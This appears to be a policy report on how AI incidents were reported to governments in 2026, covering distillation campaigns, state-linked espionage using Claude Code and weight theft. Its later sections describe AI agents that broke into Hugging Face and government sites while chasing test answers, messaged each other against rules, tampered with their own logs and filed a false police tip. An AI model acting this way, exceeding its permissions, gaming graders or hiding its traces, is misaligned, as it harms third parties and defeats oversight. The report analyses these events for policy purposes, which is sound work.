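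The best arrangement is probably for a small group in each developer's security team to hold clearances, and for researchers who study model behaviour to hold them only if they volunteer. The security team needs intelligence about thieves, but explaining a control incident rarely requires any, so agencies should be able to keep most of that analysis unclassified and share it with every developer.

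### Europe and Britain

A US developer may have to report the theft of model weights to the EU before it has any duty to report it to the US government. The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Most of the large US developers have signed a code of practice that gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

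The United States could learn of the incident from Europe. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They argued in July 2026 that the United States should invest in such an arrangement because the AI Office would soon have useful information. But the article permits sharing but doesn't require it, and it refers to foreign regulatory authorities. CISA, CAISI and the NSA don't regulate AI developers, so an agreement would need to specify which of them could receive reports.

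Sharing reports with Britain is simpler. Its AI Security Institute tests models from US developers, and the two countries agreed in 2024 to cooperate on testing. A developer can send the institute its own unclassified report directly, subject to export controls. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put the institute's annual budget at nearly $90 million and CAISI's at $15 million.

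Releasing classified findings to a foreign government requires a separate decision. US agencies can release them as the law or the president allows, or with the consent of the agency that produced them. Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s, so the NSA's finding about stolen weights would probably go first to its British counterpart, GCHQ. Britain's AI Security Institute might get only a summary. The June memorandum also calls for a State Department strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI threats with allies.

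Information from Britain can become harder to share once it reaches the US. US rules treat anything a foreign government supplies in confidence as "foreign government information" and presume that leaking it would damage national security. If the British institute told CAISI in confidence about a flaw in an American model, US officials might have to ask London before they could tell the developer. The institute could avoid this by telling the developer directly, or by stating in advance what CAISI may pass on.

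### The channel with China

The United States and China have tried for several years to set up a way to warn each other about AI emergencies. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, but that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the debut of Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 alarmed both governments.

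After a summit in September 2026, the Trump administration and Xi Jinping's government announced a dialogue on AI and, separately, a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The wording matches closely, except that the White House wrote "SI incidents" where China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

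Analysts disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would probably trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more calls, but Chan's would miss a quiet break-in at a Chinese government database, which Beijing could easily mistake for espionage. Preventing that kind of misunderstanding is the best reason to have the channel, so Triolo's threshold seems better for intrusions into government systems.

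Little of what Washington would need to say in such a case is secret. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the useful facts would be the address the attack came from, when it started and how to block it, and the developer would already have them. The developer might object to revealing a software flaw that Chinese hackers could reuse. The NSA would object to releasing anything that showed how it monitors Chinese networks, though the president could order the release. Officials should agree with developers in advance on a short warning that leaves out the flaw and the monitoring methods. Triolo thought whether the channel survived periods of tension would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

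The US and Chinese governments can't warn each other about incidents they haven't heard of. Lee and Hedlin argue that leading companies in both countries don't yet provide the information the channel would need. In China, several agencies share authority over AI companies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's logs. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to report incidents.

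The United States and China were still developing the channel in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and reported that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as in development. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that it has opened.

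## What was reported about theft of models and misuse by hostile actors

On 8 September 2026, a few weeks before that month's summit, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models. They made the accusation in joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). American companies had noticed the first signs of copying almost two years earlier.

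### How distillation differs from stealing weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Answers that show the teacher's reasoning step by step are especially valuable because the student learns a method as well as a result. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The US agencies object to companies distilling someone else's model on a huge scale, in breach of its terms of use and through accounts that hide the customer's identity.

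A thief who copies model weights needs only enough chips to run them. A company that distils a model has a large collection of the model's answers and still has to train its own model, which will learn little about subjects the questions never covered.

Investigators of a weight theft can usually look for the date the files were taken, but distillation is done through ordinary requests, many of them paid for, and the pattern may be visible only when someone compares thousands of accounts. Distillation can also go on for months, so it is hard to say when a 72-hour or 15-day reporting deadline would begin.

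### What the companies reported first

Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface the previous autumn. Microsoft told OpenAI, its business partner. OpenAI then said publicly that the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

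OpenAI gave a fuller account in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy its models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee that April. Just Security reports that OpenAI specifically accused DeepSeek employees of finding ways around its access restrictions.

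Anthropic said publicly that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google described one campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each by Anthropic's figures, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. Anthropic could see the campaign by comparing its own accounts, but it couldn't see what the same people were asking Gemini. It said it was passing technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said "We view this as larger than Anthropic" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*. He called the Chinese companies' gains substantial but couldn't put a number on them.

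It was odd that the most formal of these reports went to a congressional committee, which can hold hearings and write bills but can't trace an account or warn other targets. One explanation, from a Chinese specialist in intellectual property in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), is that US companies preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law gives them a clear claim. Without lawsuits, no court has tested the companies' evidence.

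The White House responded on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent agency heads a memo about the campaigns (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The administration's proposals included sharing intelligence with US AI companies and closer cooperation between government and industry (RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*). The State Department followed with a cable warning other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named (TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*). Developers did not get detailed public guidance until September.

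### What the advisory alleges

The agencies wrote that six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from US models since at least late 2024. Three of the six, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, were not in Anthropic's February account.

| Company | Period | US models it allegedly distilled | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
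| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving software engineering, customer service and other skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Improving Step 4's coding and agent skills |
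| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The third and fourth columns are probably the agencies' main contribution. A US developer can see suspicious requests, but it can't easily tell which Chinese model was trained on the answers. The agencies either inferred this or learned it from intelligence, which an unclassified summary would leave out.

The evidence in the advisory is thin. According to SecureWorld, the advisory cites industry disclosures about networks running tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and uses DeepSeek's own technical report to dispute the company's claim that it trained a model for $5.6 million. The advisory also says that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already reported in February. Some of the advisory therefore repeated to developers what they had already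 said.

The agencies also say the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says Beijing tacitly encourages the practice, which is a stronger claim than awareness.

Several details in the advisory look wrong. Most of the 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3 weren't available when it released R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but they don't say so.

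Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download and build on. It also includes Google's image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana.

The claim about Kimi K3 is plausible but needs more support. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Fable 5 came out only in June, and Anthropic switched it off for part of that month, so Moonshot had at most a few weeks to collect and train on "significant" data from it.

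These mistakes do little to weaken the central accusation, because three American companies had independently reported large campaigns, but they make the model-by-model lists less reliable. The developers could have caught most of the mistakes in a few minutes if the agencies had shown them a draft.

### What came back to industry

The agencies asked developers to detect suspicious use, to alter their answers to suspected distillers, and to share intelligence with one another, with cloud providers and with services that resell access to models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, which developers can look for in their own records. They include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately.

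The second request is the most contentious. The agencies recommended giving suspected distillers less useful answers, or switching them to a weaker model, without telling them. Safety researchers and outside evaluators are supposed to be told. Developers could easily mistake an honest heavy user for a distiller, and SecureWorld warns that heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers are worse. Publishing the tactic also revealed it to distillers, but this probably did little harm, since the advisory says they already check answer quality for signs of such countermeasures.

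The third request would do the most good. If OpenAI blocked a group of accounts on Monday, Anthropic and Google could look for the same payment details and timing on Tuesday. But SecureWorld observes that the advisory names no one to organize the exchange and no legal protection for participants. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers such threats among its members, but the six companies in its pilot did not include the independent resellers or xAI, whose Grok models were among the targets. The 2015 Act might not protect the exchange either, because it excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service.

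Two days after the advisory was released, WaterISAC passed it to water utilities in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The utilities train no frontier models and could do little with it, but the speed shows how useful an established sector center can be, and the equivalent center for AI was not running.

On 22 October, CyberScoop's *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) described a House proposal for NIST to write guidance on distillation and for the government to bring companies together on cyber defence. The government would then be the organizer that has been missing, though guidance alone wouldn't settle the legal question.

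### How China and the named companies responded

In February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News' requests for comment on Anthropic's accusations. The most prominent reply to the September advisory came from the Chinese government. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry also objected in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

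Mao's reported remarks don't address the advisory's lists of models and dates, to which she could have raised some valid objections. The commerce ministry had made a better argument in the summer, when Kratsios accused Moonshot over Kimi K3. According to CSET, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is common in both countries. The second claim is true, and Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. But that claim doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts, and it fits poorly with the denial.

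### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude accounts. It later attributed the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

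Anthropic said it spent the next ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after the first detection. The report doesn't name the authorities, give the date the company told them or describe any response.

The 2015 Act protected Anthropic for roughly the first two of the eight weeks before the company published its report. The Act then lapsed for the first time, until the day before publication. Nothing public suggests that the lapse delayed the report, but it gave any company deciding in October 2025 whether to send more indicators to CISA a reason to hesitate.

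Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the addresses and file signatures that let other organizations search their own logs for the same intruder. The criticism is fair because Anthropic could notify the targets it saw in its own records but couldn't know whom the group had attacked by other means. A bank that Anthropic hadn't contacted could learn from the report that the campaign existed, but not how to check whether it was a victim.

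Without indicators, outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's account. Soon after publication, the company corrected the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. It also somewhat weakened its headline claim by acknowledging that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

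Publishing the group's prompts could teach others to copy them, and the FBI may ask a company not to reveal what it knows during an investigation. These are decent reasons to withhold some details, but they don't justify withholding two-month-old server addresses very well. Anthropic could have given the addresses to CISA to circulate among defenders under a restricted label, and it may have done so privately.

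Anthropic had described doing something similar in August 2025, when it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, and demand ransoms. The company said it had given technical indicators to the authorities. A developer would want to use the same route in the case of the gang and the hospital.

No federal agency appears to have published an advisory about GTG-1002, so there is no public record of what the government added. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing on 17 December, three months after the campaign began. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, appeared.

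### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

No US frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of one of its leading models. The known cases involve other secrets or people who already had permission to see the weights.

- OpenAI, 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the FBI or the public. Executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and no customer data was involved.
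- Meta, 2023. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.
- Google, 2023 to 2024. An engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while working with companies in China. Google learned in late December 2023 that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and the FBI was searching his home in early January. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

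Google's case shows that a direct report to the FBI can work well when there is a suspect, an obvious crime and a company that wants to prosecute. Without those conditions, OpenAI decided for itself that the hacker had no foreign connection, though the FBI and NSA were much better placed to judge. Even now, none of the three state laws would require OpenAI to report such a breach.

Attempts to steal models are apparently becoming more common. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 percent of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies and said the hackers were especially interested in AI. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the number of attacks is weak evidence of how many models have been stolen.

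The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A developer could usually have kept a theft quiet without breaking the law, and so could an agency that found the weights abroad. The developer might also not have noticed a careful theft. However, Chinese companies have spent a great deal of money and effort on distillation, which would make less sense for a company that already had the weights of the newest American models.

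### Federal help against theft

The opinion article in The Cipher Brief, written before the AI Action Plan of July 2025, proposed several kinds of practical help besides classified briefings.

The article suggested that CISA, the NSA and the FBI issue detailed, voluntary security guidelines and update them regularly. These would be modeled on the federal biosafety manual, which sets out the precautions laboratories should take with each kind of dangerous organism. With such guidelines, OpenAI would have known in 2023 whom to call about being hacked. The article also suggested export rules requiring companies to secure models that they store or train abroad, where the FBI has fewer powers.

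The most promising idea is to copy the Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program. Participating electric utilities put sensors at the edge of their networks. Analysts at a national laboratory compare the traffic with government intelligence, some of it classified, and send the utilities warnings that staff without security clearances can use. An AI developer would put the sensor on the network that holds its model weights. An analyst might then recognize a foreign intelligence service's server while the files were still being transferred, and the developer could cut the connection without learning how the NSA had identified the server.

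Developers might worry that the sensors would also capture customers' conversations. They could avoid most of that by keeping the weights on a separate network, which would be good security anyway, and monitoring only that network. The program would not help against distillation, because those requests come through the same public service that customers use.

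## What was reported when AI agents acted outside their instructions

In the control incidents of 2026, developers had to report what their own agents had done, rather than wrongdoing by others such as thieves or hostile customers. They usually reported to organizations that had not noticed the incidents. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and nearly all happened while a company was training or testing a model.

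### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents had been bypassing restrictions for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, this began in May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal software service, although the agents were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, some agents had accessed the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

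On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control of it. The people leading the response weren't aware of the agents' message board or its significance. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

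At this stage OpenAI told one outside party, JFrog, which makes the software whose flaw the agents had used. It reported the flaw on 6 July, a day after opening the incident. Security teams have long reported flaws to the software's maker, but no custom established whom to tell about the more alarming fact that agents had seized part of their own developer's network. Under the October practices, the takeover would count as a control incident, which OpenAI could report to CAISI and the NSA.

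A report on 6 July probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the break-in began five days later. A report in late May would have given more than six weeks' warning. But what the internal team saw in May doesn't seem to have reached the people who ran the response in July, so the information stopped inside OpenAI before any agency could have received it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

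### How Hugging Face and the government found out

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories while looking for answers to a test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

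OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it announced this publicly on 21 July.

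OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name. If Hugging Face found it before 16 July, law enforcement may have had a clue pointing to OpenAI while the attacker was still officially unknown. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

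Little is public about what federal agencies received. Hugging Face's announcement referred to law enforcement without naming an agency, though the FBI would be the obvious choice. OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but no public account seems to name them or give the dates. The part of OpenAI's technical report on the initial response lists its outside lawyers, CrowdStrike, the independent reviewers, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no government agency. California's emergency office decided that state law didn't require a report.

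OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The AI Office is the only government body named.

### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), five weeks after it admitted responsibility. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own investigation the same day.

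OpenAI named other systems the agents had used, including an account on another company's storage service and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. It also explained the agents' behavior, which is information CAISI would want. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the right answer but believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but prioritized its goal.

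Like METR, OpenAI found that agents had tampered with their own records. A federal investigator would have wanted to know that in July, because it affects which logs investigators can trust.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the next incident would be a fairer test.

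METR and Redwood didn't examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the dates OpenAI discovered each problem come from OpenAI alone. Hugging Face's announcement and its replaced credentials support part of the timeline, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked the account of May and June.

### The Medicare email

On 18 June, before the Hugging Face breach, an unreleased OpenAI model under evaluation obtained non-public statistics from a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September, it emailed a publicly available address about the Medicare breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company says the model accessed no personal health records. Prime Minister Anthony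 Albanese made the breach public in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said he now thought it better "to inform even with partial information" and to use channels that reach several parts of a government at once.

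OpenAI had already acted on partial facts, which weakens Kwon's explanation. It told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it found the link, when it knew only that they were probably involved. The difference may be that Hugging Face had announced the attack and was investigating, whereas nobody in Australia was asking questions. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the email.

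The choice of address may be slightly more defensible than it appeared. Fischer and Presta describe a general public inbox, but Information Age says the email was a notice to the cybersecurity staff of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Both could be right if the agency publishes the address for reporting security flaws, where a researcher would normally write. But a researcher who finds a flaw usually hasn't taken government data, and a developer that has should also phone the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber incidents for the government, and keep calling until somebody confirms that they understand.

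Even a prompt notice might have moved slowly through the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra too.

OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about similar incidents. It is reviewing tests going back to November 2025, which costs more than $500,000 a day. A smaller developer couldn't afford a search on that scale, so incidents involving its agents would be less likely to be found and reported.

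There is no public sign that OpenAI told a US agency about the Medicare breach before it wrote to Australia. The State Department would have had good reason to know, since an American company's software had taken data from an ally's government. The department could also have found OpenAI a better contact than a public email address.

### US government sites and Gemini

The available reports give the least detail about incidents that targeted American agencies. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and OpenAI had disclosed this by 25 September. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites reports of attempted hacks of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and of more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website.

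It isn't public when OpenAI discovered these attempts or whether it warned the agencies before the news broke. The company said it had notified "dozens of third parties," but the statement doesn't identify them. CAISI, the center that tests OpenAI's models, is part of the Commerce Department, one of the reported targets. CAISI might have learned of the attempts from OpenAI, the department's security staff, or the news.

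If the two agencies noticed the attempts and judged them serious, they would have reported them to CISA, as federal agencies must do with cyber incidents. Like the officers who took Hugging Face's complaint, CISA would then have known about an intrusion attempt and had some network addresses, but not the explanation, which OpenAI had.

Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta don't give the date of the test or report whether Google told the three companies or any government.

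### Anthropic's review

Anthropic found its first cases after OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted it to check its own hacking evaluations. It started on 23 July and, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three organizations whose systems its models had entered. The earliest incidents dated to April. Irregular, an evaluation company, ran the test environment, which it and Anthropic had wrongly believed had no internet access.

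The most serious breach exposed several hundred rows of a real company's database. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's security tools removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July and disclosed the activity in a public post on 30 July. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the activity. It was still trying to reach the third. The FBI or CISA could have helped with this, because both regularly warn companies of break-ins to their systems. Anthropic doesn't mention notifying any government agency in the post.

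SecurityWeek reported that in August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth breach in a batch of transcripts that its first scan had skipped. The breach dated to January 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it in September.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic then widened its search to less serious behaviour and found that its models had been sending things to government websites, including 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's site. The department processed none of them.

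Accounts of the dates conflict. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), relaying the State Department, puts 19 of the applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) puts one in May 2026 and 19 that August. August 2026 seems more likely for the 19, since Hoefer also puts the applications in May and August and doesn't suggest that the months were in different years. But if PJ Media is right, the department didn't hear about most of the applications for more than 13 months.

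The other case was in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip about seeing someone near the scene. The site's spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026)). The police found the submission in their records only after Anthropic told them (Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police called the delay unacceptable.

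Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October and published its findings on 9 October. It said it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, but didn't name the agencies, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public learned about the visas from the State Department. The Federal Trade Commission said that the Super Intelligence Force did not learn until that Friday about incidents Anthropic had discovered in late September. The Force responded by demanding immediate disclosure.

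Because Haiku 4.5 is a small model, a reporting law that covers only the most powerful models might miss a case like the Philadelphia one. A false lead can waste police time regardless of how much computing power went into the model that wrote it.

### How long the notices took

All dates in the table are from 2026, and the visa dates follow the more likely account. The last column shows the number of days until the developer first contacted the affected party.

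| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | First notice to affected party | First notice to a government body | Public disclosure | Days from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though the victim already knew of the breach | By 16 July, Hugging Face to law enforcement (agency not named); date of OpenAI's own notice unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 |
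| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 10 September, Services Australia | Late September, by the prime minister | 84 |
| OpenAI: US government sites | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not reached by 30 July) | Unknown | 30 July | 88–117 for the earliest |
| Anthropic: fourth organization | January | August | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown |
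| Google: three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | After a newspaper's inquiry, date unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October, State Department | 9 October | 130–160 for May, 38–68 for August |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October, Philadelphia police | 9 October | 81 |

Hoefer points out that an incident has separate dates for when it happened, when the company detected it and when the company told someone. In both cases, most of the delay came before detection. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and nine more to report it. In the case of the three organizations, it took about three months or more to find the earliest breach and three days to send notices. A strict reporting deadline would shorten only the time between detection and reporting, so monitoring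 would help victims more.

The second period still varied a lot. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found the breach. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police and at least eight to tell the State Department. Only the notices to Hugging Face and to Anthropic's three organizations could have met a 72-hour deadline, and both came in July, when the whole industry was paying attention.

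The least serious cases should have been the easiest to report, but they weren't the quickest. A false tip in a spam folder needs almost no investigation. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for finding it late, because it searched for serious break-ins first, but a much weaker excuse for taking another nine days to report it. It may have wanted to present all its findings together, which makes more sense for a single public report than for notifying a police department.

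### Who noticed first

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that clearly detected the intrusion on its own. Two of Anthropic's three organizations and the Philadelphia police had noticed nothing. Agencies that relied on victims to report control incidents would miss most of the cases in the table.

Other outsiders have also found incidents. In May, an attack involving hundreds of packages hit RubyGems, a software registry, which had to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The institute didn't have to persuade the developer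 to share its logs, because it was running the test. CAISI could learn about some incidents the same way if it did more of its own testing with agents.

Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's review. In their reviews, the two companies found the Medicare breach, the four other break-ins, the visa applications and the police tip. OpenAI would probably have found its part of the Hugging Face attack anyway, since its own alert came on 19 July and the stolen credentials were in the agents' files. But Anthropic probably would not have started reading old transcripts that week without the publicity.

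### Which agencies heard

When an agent's actions affected a government body, the company told that body, as happened with Services Australia, the State Department and the Philadelphia police after an agent had used their websites. The public accounts name no US agency that received a developer's report about incidents whose victims were private companies. The one exception to this pattern is the White House, which Anthropic briefed on cases that involved government agencies.

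CISA, the FBI, the NSA and CAISI don't appear by name in any of these notices. Some of these agencies probably heard something, given OpenAI's statement about law enforcement and other authorities. But a company that tells only the victim leaves out everyone who could connect one victim with another. Someone at CISA who received both Anthropic's and OpenAI's notices in the same week could have asked every other developer to check its tests.

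All of the notices with known dates went out before the October practices, so those cases can't show whether developers will follow the practices. Google's case could if its notices came later, but their dates aren't public.

### Why the sample is weak

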